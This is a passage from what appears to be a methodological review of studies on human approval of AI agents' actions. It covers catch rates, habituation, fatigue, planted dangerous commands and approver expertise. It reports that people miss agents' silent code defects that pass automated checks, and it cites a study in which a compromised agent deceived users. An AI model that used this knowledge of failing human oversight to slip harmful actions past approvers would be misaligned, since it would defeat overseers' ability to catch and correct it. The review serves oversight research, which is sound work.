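*Looks Fine to Me*, the study of programmers and a coding agent, comes closest to testing this with AI agents. The researchers kept the overall share of defects fixed and varied what came just before each one. Each of the 36 programmers did six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and one that visibly failed them. In one task, the silent defect left refunds out of a customer's bill. Handing over code with a silent defect is comparable to approving a dangerous action, although participants were reviewing finished work and could fix it themselves.

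Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Rarity can't explain why the other 61% went unresolved, because two-thirds of the tasks had a defect of some kind. Participants did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35, and they misread that evidence in five of those.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came right after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people check properly for a while, until a single success undoes this.

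The second group consisted of only six people, and the researchers themselves call the result suggestive. A different comparison raises more doubt. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure resolved 39%. If the benefit of a failure merely wore off, the rate should fall back to about 39%, not to 9%. Perhaps a correct result after a failure is especially reassuring, but six people with difficult tasks and some bad luck would look much the same. Success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An adjustment for this left the difference significant, but it had very little data to work with. (The counts also don't quite add up: 12 and 1 make 13, while the reported 40% for all defects after a failure implies 14. The published P value of 0.023 fits 13 of 24, so the missing one probably belongs to the first group.)

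Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The resolution rate rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). About 92% of participants made extra checks in the first round and 91% in the second, so they seem to have checked better rather than more often. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap in the questions. However, everyone received the feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice on the first three tasks. An approval study that reveals results halfway through would have the same problem, and its second half would probably overstate what people catch at work, where a mistake may go unnoticed for months.

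### Planting one kind of danger

The prevalence of each kind of danger also matters. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game and found that detection rose with the logarithm of how often an item appeared. Players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

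*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find rare ones. Students searched for rare letters, with extra displays added that contained a planted letter and gave immediate feedback. When there were two possible targets, T and O, planting only one of them raised detection of that letter but not the other. In a further experiment, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% although people inspected no more items than before. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because their eyes went first to shapes that resembled the letter planted most often.

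By the same logic, an approval study that plants a dozen file deletions may teach participants to look for deletions without making them any better at noticing a data leak. The measured catch rate would then be too high for deletions and would not apply to leaks. Planting can also make people flag more actions whether or not they are dangerous. In one experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding fake targets to a simulated screening task helped people find more of the real ones, but the false alarm rate nearly tripled, to 20%, and people got no better at telling targets from non-targets.

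### How many to plant

Researchers can plant one dangerous action per participant, plant many, or vary the proportion of dangerous actions between groups and extrapolate to the real-world proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people catch 75% of dangerous actions when half the requests are dangerous, 57% when a tenth are, and 36% when one in 100 is. Each participant reads 100 requests, which takes about 27 minutes.

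One person's decisions are not independent. If the correlation between them is ρ, then m of them carry as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten decisions are worth 3.6, and no number of them is worth more than five. These are the sample sizes for a margin of five points either way:

| Design | Catch rate it yields | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| One planted action each | 36% | About 350 |
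| Ten each | 57% | About 105 |
| Fifty each | 75% | About 60 |
| Half the people see ten and half see fifty, extrapolated to 1% prevalence | 36% | About 1,040 |

If the real prevalence is 1%, planting fifty dangerous actions per participant requires the fewest people but gives an estimate that is 39 points too high. This design might still be sensible for comparing two screens, provided that performance on both falls by about the same amount when dangerous actions become rare. Planting one action per participant gives the right estimate but requires about six times as many people. It also prevents participants from learning from earlier planted actions, but, as in Anthropic's study, it can't show how much people differ.

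Extrapolation looks like a bargain and turns out to be the most expensive of the four, because a small error in the slope grows with distance. It does have some theory behind it. For an approver who chooses the best threshold,

Φ⁻¹(catch rate) = d′/2 − (ln β)/d′,

and with fixed payoffs ln β changes in step with the logarithm of the odds that a request is safe. Plotted this way, catch rates should fall on a straight line. The search experiments come close. A line through Wolfe's results at 50% and 10% prevalence predicts 32% misses at 1%, and people missed 30%. A line through Fleck and Mitroff's two higher levels predicts 29% misses at 2%, against an actual 31%.

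Extrapolation becomes worthwhile when the real prevalence is so low that most sessions would contain no dangerous action. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, only one participant in ten would see a dangerous action, and the direct method would need about 2,300 people. Extrapolating from the groups at 50% and 10% would need about 1,400, if the line stays straight over a hundredfold drop in prevalence that nobody has tested. Using groups at 10% and 1% would need about 1,500 and require extrapolating over only a tenfold drop.

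## Session length, habituation and fatigue

The sample sizes above assume that participants judge their hundredth request as well as their first. Anthropic's testers apparently got worse, catching about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers also told Salerno and colleagues that they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry.

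A company can't do much about people catching less until it knows the cause. A break may help someone who has been watching for too long, but it won't help someone who has concluded that the agent is safe.

### Four reasons for catching less

Four effects lower an approver's catch rate. A vigilance decrement is a fall in detection during a continuous period of watching for rare events. Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt because the person has seen it many times. Tiredness comes from long hours or too little sleep. Learned trust grows as an agent keeps behaving well, and it can be justified, since an approver whose agent has done nothing wrong for two months has good reason to check it less. Different things restore the catch rate for each effect, so an experiment can tell the effects apart by testing what restores it.

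| | Builds up over | What should restore the catch rate | Visible in a 20-minute session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Minutes of unbroken watching | An interruption, a break or feedback | In part |
| Habituation | Repeated exposure to the same prompt | A prompt that looks different, or time without prompts | In part |
| Tiredness | Hours of work | Sleep or a long rest | Hardly |
| Learned trust | Weeks of good results | Evidence that the agent makes serious mistakes | Hardly |

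The evidence on vigilance goes back to 1948, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional irregular movements. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that detection had clearly fallen after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Skinner and Giesbrecht report that some newer tasks produce a decline within three minutes. Approving an agent's commands is less monotonous than watching a dial, because the approver has other work between prompts, so these figures may not apply to it.

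*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes a change of stimulus as a litmus test for habituation. Rats could switch on a light at the front of their chamber, and did so less and less over half an hour. When the same response switched on a light at the rear instead, they responded more again, so fatigue alone did not explain the decline. The equivalent test at an approval gate is to change how the prompt looks and see whether people start catching problems again. Time without the stimulus also helps restore the response, though *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* notes that some of the loss can last for days or weeks.

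People need longer breaks to recover from fatigue. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* recommends a break after every two hours of continuous work and reports that the break improves attention for only about the first half hour back on duty. *Give me a break!*, a meta-analysis of short breaks, suggests that breaks of less than ten minutes can restore people's energy without restoring their performance on demanding mental tasks.

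Breaks are an imperfect test of fatigue. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, participants did three ten-minute blocks of a vigilance task, took a break, and then did a fourth block. Their sensitivity in the fourth block was still lower than in the first. The effect of redesigning a prompt is also ambiguous, because the new prompt may work as an interruption. Researchers therefore learn more from comparing several remedies than from trying one.

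Learned trust can also start much sooner than the table suggests. The approver with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who loses $90 for a miss and $10 for a false refusal might start out believing that one request in ten is dangerous, but only as firmly as if she had seen ten requests. After 50 harmless requests, her best estimate would be one in 60. The best threshold for that estimate is 1.94, up from 1, and using it would cut her catch rate from 84% to 52%, even though she reads as carefully as ever. Something like this may explain part of the classic vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supports the idea that people at first overestimate how common targets are and then correct themselves.

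Most approval studies are too short to show habituation or fatigue. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study each saw only six malicious requests, which leaves about three catches or misses in each half of the session.

### The decline among Anthropic's testers

Each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people and don't show whether any individual tester got worse. Testers who had seen 50 prompts before the planted one may also have differed in other ways from those who hadn't.

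Differences in the mix of testers could produce Anthropic's figures of 17% caught early and 5% caught late without any habituation. Suppose careful testers catch 20% of planted commands and hurried testers catch 4%, throughout the session. If the vendor planted the command after a set time, hurried testers would have clicked through more prompts by then, so they would make up more of the late group. An early group in which 13 of every 16 testers are careful would catch 17%, and a late group in which one in 16 is careful would catch 5%. The bias could also run the other way. If careless testers gave up early, the people who reached 50 prompts would be the diligent ones, and the true decline would be steeper than the measured one.

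Researchers could remove the problem by giving everyone a session with the same number of prompts, randomizing the position of the planted command for each person, and continuing the session afterwards. The early and late groups would then contain the same kinds of people. In its published account, Anthropic does not say whether the position was random, how many testers were in each group or how uncertain the two rates are, so the question remains open.

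Chance looks like a less likely explanation for the 5% rate among testers who had seen 50 or more prompts first. If no group did better than 17%, that group can have included at most 28% of the testers, or about 300 people, because a larger share would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. With 300 people, the 5% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and even with 100, a 95% interval runs only from about 2% to 11%. The late commands also don't seem to have been harder to recognise, since the auto mode classifier blocked about the same share of them however long the session had run.

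Earlier research also makes a real decline plausible. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, summarises two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that resemble Anthropic's. In one, the text of a dialog box changed after people had got used to it, and only 14% noticed immediately. In the other, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

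If the decline is real, the testers' refusals of safe prompts would help explain it. The table assumes that their sensitivity was 1.2 at the start, which Anthropic did not measure:

| What has changed after 50 prompts | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (early in the session) | 17% | 1.6% |
| The threshold has risen | 5% | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity has fallen | 5% | 1.6% |
| Testers approve seven prompts in ten without reading them | 5% | 0.5% |

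The vendor may already have the data to tell these apart, because every session included ordinary prompts, but it would need many of them because the rates are all tiny. Thomson and colleagues, whose work Klein and Feltmate review, addressed this problem by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals and including words for other animals, which are easier to mistake for targets than words for household objects. Across all the words, people seemed to lose sensitivity over time. When Thomson and colleagues compared only the targets with the words for other animals, the loss disappeared and only a rise in the threshold remained. An approval study could do the same by including safe commands that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of temporary files.

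### Three weeks of security warnings

Vance and colleagues followed the same people for days and then weeks, which no approval study has yet done. In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, they scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes for half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed, for example by turning red or jiggling.

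The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones each day, to separate fatigue from habituation. A tired person should pay less attention to everything, while a habituated person should still look properly at something new. People fixed their eyes on 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. The researchers estimated that a person lost about 0.76 fixations between the first and fourth showing on a given day and regained about 0.37 overnight, so roughly half of each day's loss carried over to the next.

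People who look less at a warning can still obey it, because they may recognise it at a glance. The field experiment measured what people did. Students installed and ranked three apps every weekday for three weeks on their own Android phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were forbidden, such as deleting the user's photos or charging her credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on them. Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part for long enough to be included. They saw 7,248 warnings, about five per student each weekday, and 2,695 of these included a forbidden permission.

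| | Refused forbidden permissions at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warning kept changing its appearance | 87% | 76% |
| Everyone | 87% | 64% |

Students who accepted a forbidden permission suffered no consequences, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect and reply that it applied equally to both groups. It therefore can't explain the 21-point gap between the groups, which must come from the warning's appearance. But the group that saw changing warnings also dropped 11 points, which could be due to habituation, learned trust or boredom with the task.

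Time away from warnings also seemed to help in the field. The odds of refusing a forbidden permission were about 2.2 times as high after a day or more without warnings, although this was significant only on a one-sided test.

The field experiment is the best available evidence that people who know exactly what to refuse will refuse it less often after weeks of repetition. But more than a third of the warnings were dangerous, a far larger share than an approver is likely to see. The analysis covers only the dangerous warnings, so there is no false refusal rate to help distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a higher threshold for refusing.

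Vance and colleagues point out that a laboratory can't reproduce the spacing of real warnings, because fitting a day's worth of warnings into an hour leaves no time for recovery. They still consider laboratory sessions a useful proxy, since their two experiments showed similar patterns. This supports using short sessions to test whether people habituate and whether a new design slows habituation, but it gives little basis for estimating how far a catch rate will have fallen after a month at work.

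### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

The longest record of people checking agents' work comes from open-source software. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project's code, and a reviewer can approve it, request changes or just comment.

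| | Reviewers' first tenth of reviews | Their last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comparing the first and second halves of each reviewer's record gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because it averages over the extremes. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less approving.

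Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have habituated and stopped looking closely. They may have had too much to review, since the median wait between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Or the agents may have written better code. Yu and colleagues favour habituation combined with a growing workload, mainly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected as thoroughly as before.

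However, the number of comments does not measure how closely reviewers inspect the code. A reviewer who reads every line of a flawless change has nothing to comment on, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, often from the same reviewers.

The other checks also leave open the possibility that the agents' code improved. The typical pull request did not get smaller, but a change of the same size can contain fewer mistakes. Approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which is evidence against a general rise in leniency. But this would also be expected if only the agents had improved, and all four of the main agents received updates that year. The strongest evidence against better code as the explanation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. However, experience and date rise together for every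 reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. The waiting time used to measure workload includes hours when the request sat unopened, and reviewers whose waits grew most were not significantly more likely to become more approving.

The data include no measure of whether the code deserved approval. Suppose that at first 30 pull requests in 100 are good enough and reviewers approve exactly those. Later they approve 37 in 100. Perhaps 37 are now good enough and the reviewers still make no mistakes, or perhaps only 30 are and seven of the approvals are mistakes. Researchers could distinguish these cases by counting the bugs later found in approved code, or by asking fresh reviewers to judge a mixture of early and late pull requests without knowing which were which.

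Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested such rival explanations separately in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to over a million software reminders about recommended care. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to follow a reminder. The likelihood fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Response rates for six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, whereas habituation should have produced a decline. These findings come from comparisons between clinicians rather than an experiment, and ignoring a reminder one has already considered may be sensible. Still, they suggest that people do not tune out every repeated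 message, and that a company might gain more from cutting redundant prompts than from reducing workload.

Experienced users of agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. So they don't simply stop paying attention as they gain experience.

### A reviewer made of assumptions

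Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation to ask how many of an agent's actions a company should send to a person. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she has handled a set number of requests, her capacity C. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. For a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests,

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

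When an automatic guard scores 125 actions and sends the riskier ones to a human reviewer, more review makes the system less safe beyond a certain point. If the guard sends too few, dangerous actions run without review, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy sends her 64% of the actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending her everything lets 57% through.

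As Turan says, that conclusion follows from the formula. Any reviewer who starts out perfect and tires quickly enough will produce it. The formula also leaves out most of what the experiments above found to matter. The simulated reviewer never recovers, overnight or after a break, and 50 requests tire her equally whether they take an hour or a week. Even the paper's finding that reviewers disagree about which actions are risky comes from three personas played by a language model, not from people.

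The simulation can't stand in for human data because its result depends on the capacity it assumes for the reviewer. After 50 requests, her reliability is 20% if her capacity is 10, 50% if it is 25 and 100% if it is 50. Turan tried all three values, and no human data favour one over another. The simulation also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, which looks wrong, at least for people like Anthropic's testers, who caught only about 17% when they were fresh. The simulation is more useful as a reason to measure how reliability changes as requests accumulate, and Turan calls for a human study that would do so.

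### What a study of change over time needs

A study that follows approvers through a session needs at least these features:

- Everyone faces the same number of prompts, and the planted action comes at a random position. Researchers report how many people quit before reaching it.
- The same dangerous actions appear early for some people and late for others, so that difficulty does not change with position.
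- Researchers report false refusals at each stage, and include some safe requests that look suspicious.
- Prompts come at two speeds, so that 50 of them take some people 25 minutes and others 100. Otherwise nobody can separate the effect of repetition from the effect of time.
- Before the last stretch, a random quarter of the participants take a break, a quarter get a prompt with a new design, a quarter learn of a serious mistake the agent has made, and the rest carry on as before.

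With one planted action per person, researchers would need just over 100 people at each of two positions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%. Detecting a fall from 17% to 12% would take about 770 at each. Testing remedies would also take many people. To detect that a break brings the catch rate from 5% back up to 11%, researchers would need about 320 people with the break and 320 without.

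Studying tiredness requires sessions that last a full working day, with some participants returning after a night's sleep. Studying learned trust requires weeks with the same agent and an independent record of how often its actions were dangerous. Without that record, researchers can't tell a careless approver from one who has correctly learned that the agent's actions are rarely dangerous.

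## Who the participants are and what they know

An approver who has worked with the same agent for weeks also knows the project it works on, including which folders matter and which scripts run at night. A participant who opened a test project ten minutes ago knows none of this, however skilled she is.

Expertise at an approval gate has three parts. General skill means being able to read a command or a piece of code and work out what it does. Knowledge of security risks means knowing what can go wrong and what an attack looks like. Knowledge of the system means knowing what is on this particular machine or in this project. A security consultant on her first day at a company has general skill and knows the risks, while an office manager who has run the company's billing for ten years may know only the system.

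### What is in the folder

Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder called exports_2023. At one company, a script rebuilds that folder every night. At another, it holds the only copy of the invoices from before a change of accounting software. An approver would see the same prompt at both companies. She could work out from general skill that the command will delete everything in the folder, and from knowledge of risks that she may not get it back. But she has to know what the folder holds to tell whether deleting it would be harmless or ruinous.

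An outsider who doesn't know what the folders contain can't tell ruinous deletions from harmless ones, so her sensitivity (d′) is zero. If she refuses 30% of deletion requests, she stops on average 30% of the ruinous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. An insider who knows the contents of nine folders in ten, and approves deleting the others, stops on average 90% of the ruinous deletions and none of the harmless ones. A study that recruited outsiders would greatly underestimate how well insiders catch ruinous deletions.

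Researchers can give participants some of this knowledge by letting them open the folder or by showing the history on the screen, as Hossain and colleagues did. They can also plant only actions that anyone would recognise as dangerous, but then the catch rate applies only to those actions. Neither approach reproduces an insider's memory or the overconfidence that may come with it.

### Knowing about risks

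In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew more about security risks approved agents' actions less carefully. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

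This doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Developers who know the risks may be better at recognising that their own reviews are superficial, or people who tick many boxes on one survey question may tick many on the next. By contrast, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of an agent's changes, less often approved four of the seven types of action without careful review.

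*Are You Sure?* suggests the opposite. Among the participants who noticed that something was wrong with their agent, 81% had previously heard of or experienced problems with AI, compared with 65% of the rest. Both results could be right, because Wu and colleagues asked about habits, while *Are You Sure?* asked whether people had noticed anything odd. Neither study randomly assigned what participants knew beforehand.

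### Did technical experts do worse?

*Are You Sure?* also claims that technical experts were worse than other people at noticing a compromised agent. Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email or assessing a programmer's code.

The earlier figure, that only 8.6% noticed the deception, covers only the 183 people who got the weakest warning, the disclaimer at the start. It seems to be a share of tasks, not people, because 47 of their 549 tasks comes to 8.6%, while no whole number of people out of 183 does. The researchers list 85 of all 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one task. Noticing something odd was much easier than understanding it, since people in the group with the weakest warning correctly described the problem only 2.7% of the time.

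The counts below follow from the published percentages and group sizes:

| Warning | IT and technical workers noticed | Everyone else noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%) | 33 of 342 (9.6%) |
| Reminder beside each reply | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) |
| Alert that interrupted the work | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) |

Technical workers noticed slightly less in every row. Across all the warnings, they noticed something in 12.3% of tasks, compared with 15.2% for everyone else. The margin of error on this 2.9-point gap is about 4.5 points, and probably wider because that estimate treats each person's three answers as independent. The group sizes are also puzzling, because the text describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while the tables list 183, 60 and 60.

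A bigger problem is who counted as an expert. The researchers describe their experts as people with advanced IT or coding expertise, but there were 119, exactly the number of participants who gave IT or technical work as their occupation. The 24 healthcare workers therefore counted as general users even if they were preparing the medical report. Programmers counted as experts on every task, including comparing taxi fares, although only two of the nine tasks involved code.

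The gaps were somewhat larger in those two tasks. When participants asked the agent to recommend a software library, none of the technical workers noticed a problem, compared with 8.1% of the others. When they assessed a candidate's code, 9.1% of the technical workers and 13.5% of the others noticed one. The researchers give no group sizes or significance tests for these comparisons. The percentages would fit 22 technical workers and 37 others. If those were the sizes, three people noticed the problem with the library, and there was about a one in four chance that all three would be among the others by chance alone.

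The participants without technical jobs may not have been novices. According to the appendix, the researchers gave the coding tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the comparison may be between programmers with technical jobs and programmers with other jobs. Every task also contained a deception, so the study could not measure a false alarm rate. Without one, we can't tell whether technical workers were worse at spotting problems or only less willing to call something unusual.

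The study gives good reason to doubt that a technical job makes people much better at noticing a compromised agent, but it doesn't show that the job makes them worse. It also provides little evidence about how experts perform on their own systems, because the researchers supplied the CVs, inboxes and code in the tasks.

### Twenty-eight employees of one firm

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested people who already knew AI agents well. Its three studies had 12 participants each, all employees of one large technology firm. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, so there were 28 participants in total. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web on a user's behalf.

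In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people realised this. Technical skill doesn't help much with an assumption like that, because participants shopping for an invented family can't check it against where they live, as a real customer could.

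The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, though, so the tasks may explain the difference.

For the third study, the researchers built the list into a new screen. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the existing screen for four and the new one for the other four. The counts in the table follow from the published averages and percentages:

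| | Existing screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new screen but didn't find more of them, and they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The last two rows are the worrying ones. With the existing screen, people felt less sure when accepting wrong answers than right ones, so doubt was a useful reason to check again. With the new screen, they felt about equally sure either way.

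These results come from very few answers. The difference in time is based on 13 catches per screen. Its effect size is −0.65 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may be no difference. The rise in false confidence is based on 11 mistakes per screen. Its effect size is 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

A sample like this can show that a problem exists. People who know agents well missed nearly half of the errors, and a screen that felt more helpful did not change that. But the sample can't show how often users in general miss errors, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues state that their participants don't represent those users. People at the same firm also share tools and habits, so recruiting more of them would make the estimate more precise for that firm without showing how much firms differ.

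Technology workers missed 46% of errors, but other people wouldn't necessarily miss more, because the miss rate depends on effort as well as skill. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task again themselves, though several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life. The participants might therefore miss more errors at home than they did in the study, while a less skilled customer who is about to pay for the passes might check the price more carefully than they did.

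### Students, freelancers and company developers

The most direct evidence on whether one kind of participant can substitute for another comes from a series of studies of password storage. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reviews experiments in which students, freelancers and company developers all did the same task, writing the code that registers users on a website. Only some were explicitly told to store passwords securely. The experiment with 20 students described earlier was the first in the series.

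*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports that 14 of the 20 students who received the instruction attempted a secure solution, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) reports that 15 of 22 freelancers submitted secure code with the instruction and 5 of 21 without it. The instruction made a difference of 60 percentage points for students and 44 for freelancers. With groups this small, chance could easily explain why one difference is larger. The student figures also count attempts, while the freelancer figures count secure submissions.

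Company developers stored passwords more securely than either of the other groups, so the level of security did not carry over between groups, but the ranking of the study conditions did. Company developers also behaved differently without the instruction, and like the students, they did somewhat better with a programming framework that had secure storage built in than with one that left it to them. Naiakshina and colleagues conclude that researchers can recruit students when they want to compare conditions.

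This is somewhat encouraging for studies that compare approval screens, but a screen can suit one group and not another, whereas an explicit instruction and a built-in tool are likely to help almost anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-programmers catch 55% of dangerous actions with a plain-language summary and 25% with the raw command, while programmers catch 60% with the summary and 70% with the command. Researchers who tested only non-programmers would choose the summary, which is the worse screen for programmers, and no adjustment to the overall catch rate would correct that mistake.

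Writing code is also a different job from approving it. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021), in *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, came closer to an approval gate by asking 44 freelancers to review code that stored passwords insecurely. Almost half wanted to release it, although the freelancers said they felt responsible for security. Their security awareness again differed significantly depending on whether they were told to consider security. Since all the reviewers were freelancers, the study can't show whether company developers would have been less willing to release the code.

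### When non-experts are the right sample

Recruiting participants without technical skills weakens a study only if the people who approve the agent's actions in real use have those skills. People who let an agent shop, book travel or answer email are often not programmers, so a study of such an agent that recruited only engineers would not represent its users. Yan's decision to exclude people in the software industry made sense for a study of an everyday assistant. Even coding agents have users who are not programmers by profession. In Wu and colleagues' survey aimed at developers, only 53% of respondents worked as software developers or engineers.

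For a product with mixed users, researchers can measure each group separately and weight the results:

overall catch rate = Σ (group's share of dangerous requests × group's catch rate).

The weights are each group's share of requests, not its share of people. Suppose programmers make up 60% of users and catch 50% of dangerous actions, while everyone else catches 30%. If everyone sees equally many dangerous requests, the overall catch rate is 42%. If programmers use the agent all day and see 90% of the dangerous requests, the rate is 48%. In that case, a company that wants to know how many dangerous actions will get through needs the 48% figure. A regulator who wants to know how well the average user is protected should weight by people, which gives 42% in both cases.

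### Checking that programmers can program

Researchers who need programmers can't rely on people's own descriptions of their skills. *Do you really code?* (2021) found that 42% of self-declared programmers on one online platform did not meet its criteria. If real programmers catch 50% of dangerous actions and non-programmers catch 20%, a sample that is 42% non-programmers would catch 37%.

That study tested 16 screening questions on 249 people and recommended six. Other researchers still use them. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026), a survey of open-source software contributors, admitted only people who answered all its screening questions correctly, including one on what a short piece of pseudocode returns.

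Anyone can now use a chatbot to answer such questions. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) switched to tasks with written answers for this reason, but chatbots can write those too. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) showed code as images because free chatbot accounts limited the number of questions about images, but applicants can get round this with a paid account. Asking applicants to explain a few lines of code on a short video call, or recruiting through employers, would make it harder to cheat. Both cost more and may put off people who guard their privacy, who could be some of the more careful approvers.

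### From a population to a reported result

The following procedure would make it much clearer whom a catch rate describes:

1. **Name the approver.** "Users of AI agents" is too vague. "Developers at small firms who let a coding agent change their own live systems" says what they know and how they relate to the system.
2. **Supply or measure knowledge of the system.** Participants can bring their own projects, or they can spend time with the test project and take a quiz on it before the first prompt, for example on which folders have a backup. Questions about security risks should wait until after the last prompt, to avoid priming.
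3. **Test skill in a separate session.** The screening for *Reading Between the Code Lines* took about three minutes and cost £0.30 per person. Holding it days earlier also makes the purpose of the main study harder to guess.
4. **Fix the exclusion rules in advance, and don't base them on how people approve.** Wu and colleagues cut 583 submissions to 203, and 251 of those they dropped had taken under 13 minutes. This is sensible for a survey, but an approval study needs to keep people who rush their approvals, so researchers should judge carelessness from the screening test.
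5. **Choose the subgroups and their sizes before recruiting.** *Looks Fine to Me*, for example, examined how oversight varied with programming experience. With one planted action per person, researchers need about 170 people in each of two subgroups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 35%.
6. **Report catches and false refusals as counts for each subgroup, then the weighted total.** The report should also give the number of people who declined to take part, since their absence can bias the sample, a problem that field trials share.

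## The same task measured in the laboratory and at work

Researchers can directly measure the total gap between an approval study and real work by having people do the same task in both settings. Adding up separate estimates of the effects of differences in stakes, pay, prevalence, session length and participants won't give this total, because some of these differences raise the catch rate, others lower it, and they can interact.

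Anthropic, scalex.dev, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues each measured approvals in only one setting. The comparisons below come from studies of drivers, radiologists, people browsing the web and child-welfare workers. They remain analogies until someone measures an agent approval task both in the laboratory and at work.

### Getting the level right, or only the order

Researchers who use driving simulators distinguish absolute from relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure, such as speed, if people produce the same values in it as in a real car. It has relative validity if the values differ but respond to changes in driving conditions in the same direction and by a similar amount, for example if a narrower lane slows drivers about equally in both.

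Suppose a laboratory finds a catch rate of 50% with one approval screen and 70% with another. If the rates at work are 20% and 40%, the laboratory results have relative validity, because they correctly show which screen is better and by roughly how much. If the rates at work are 30% and 25%, the results have neither relative nor absolute validity.

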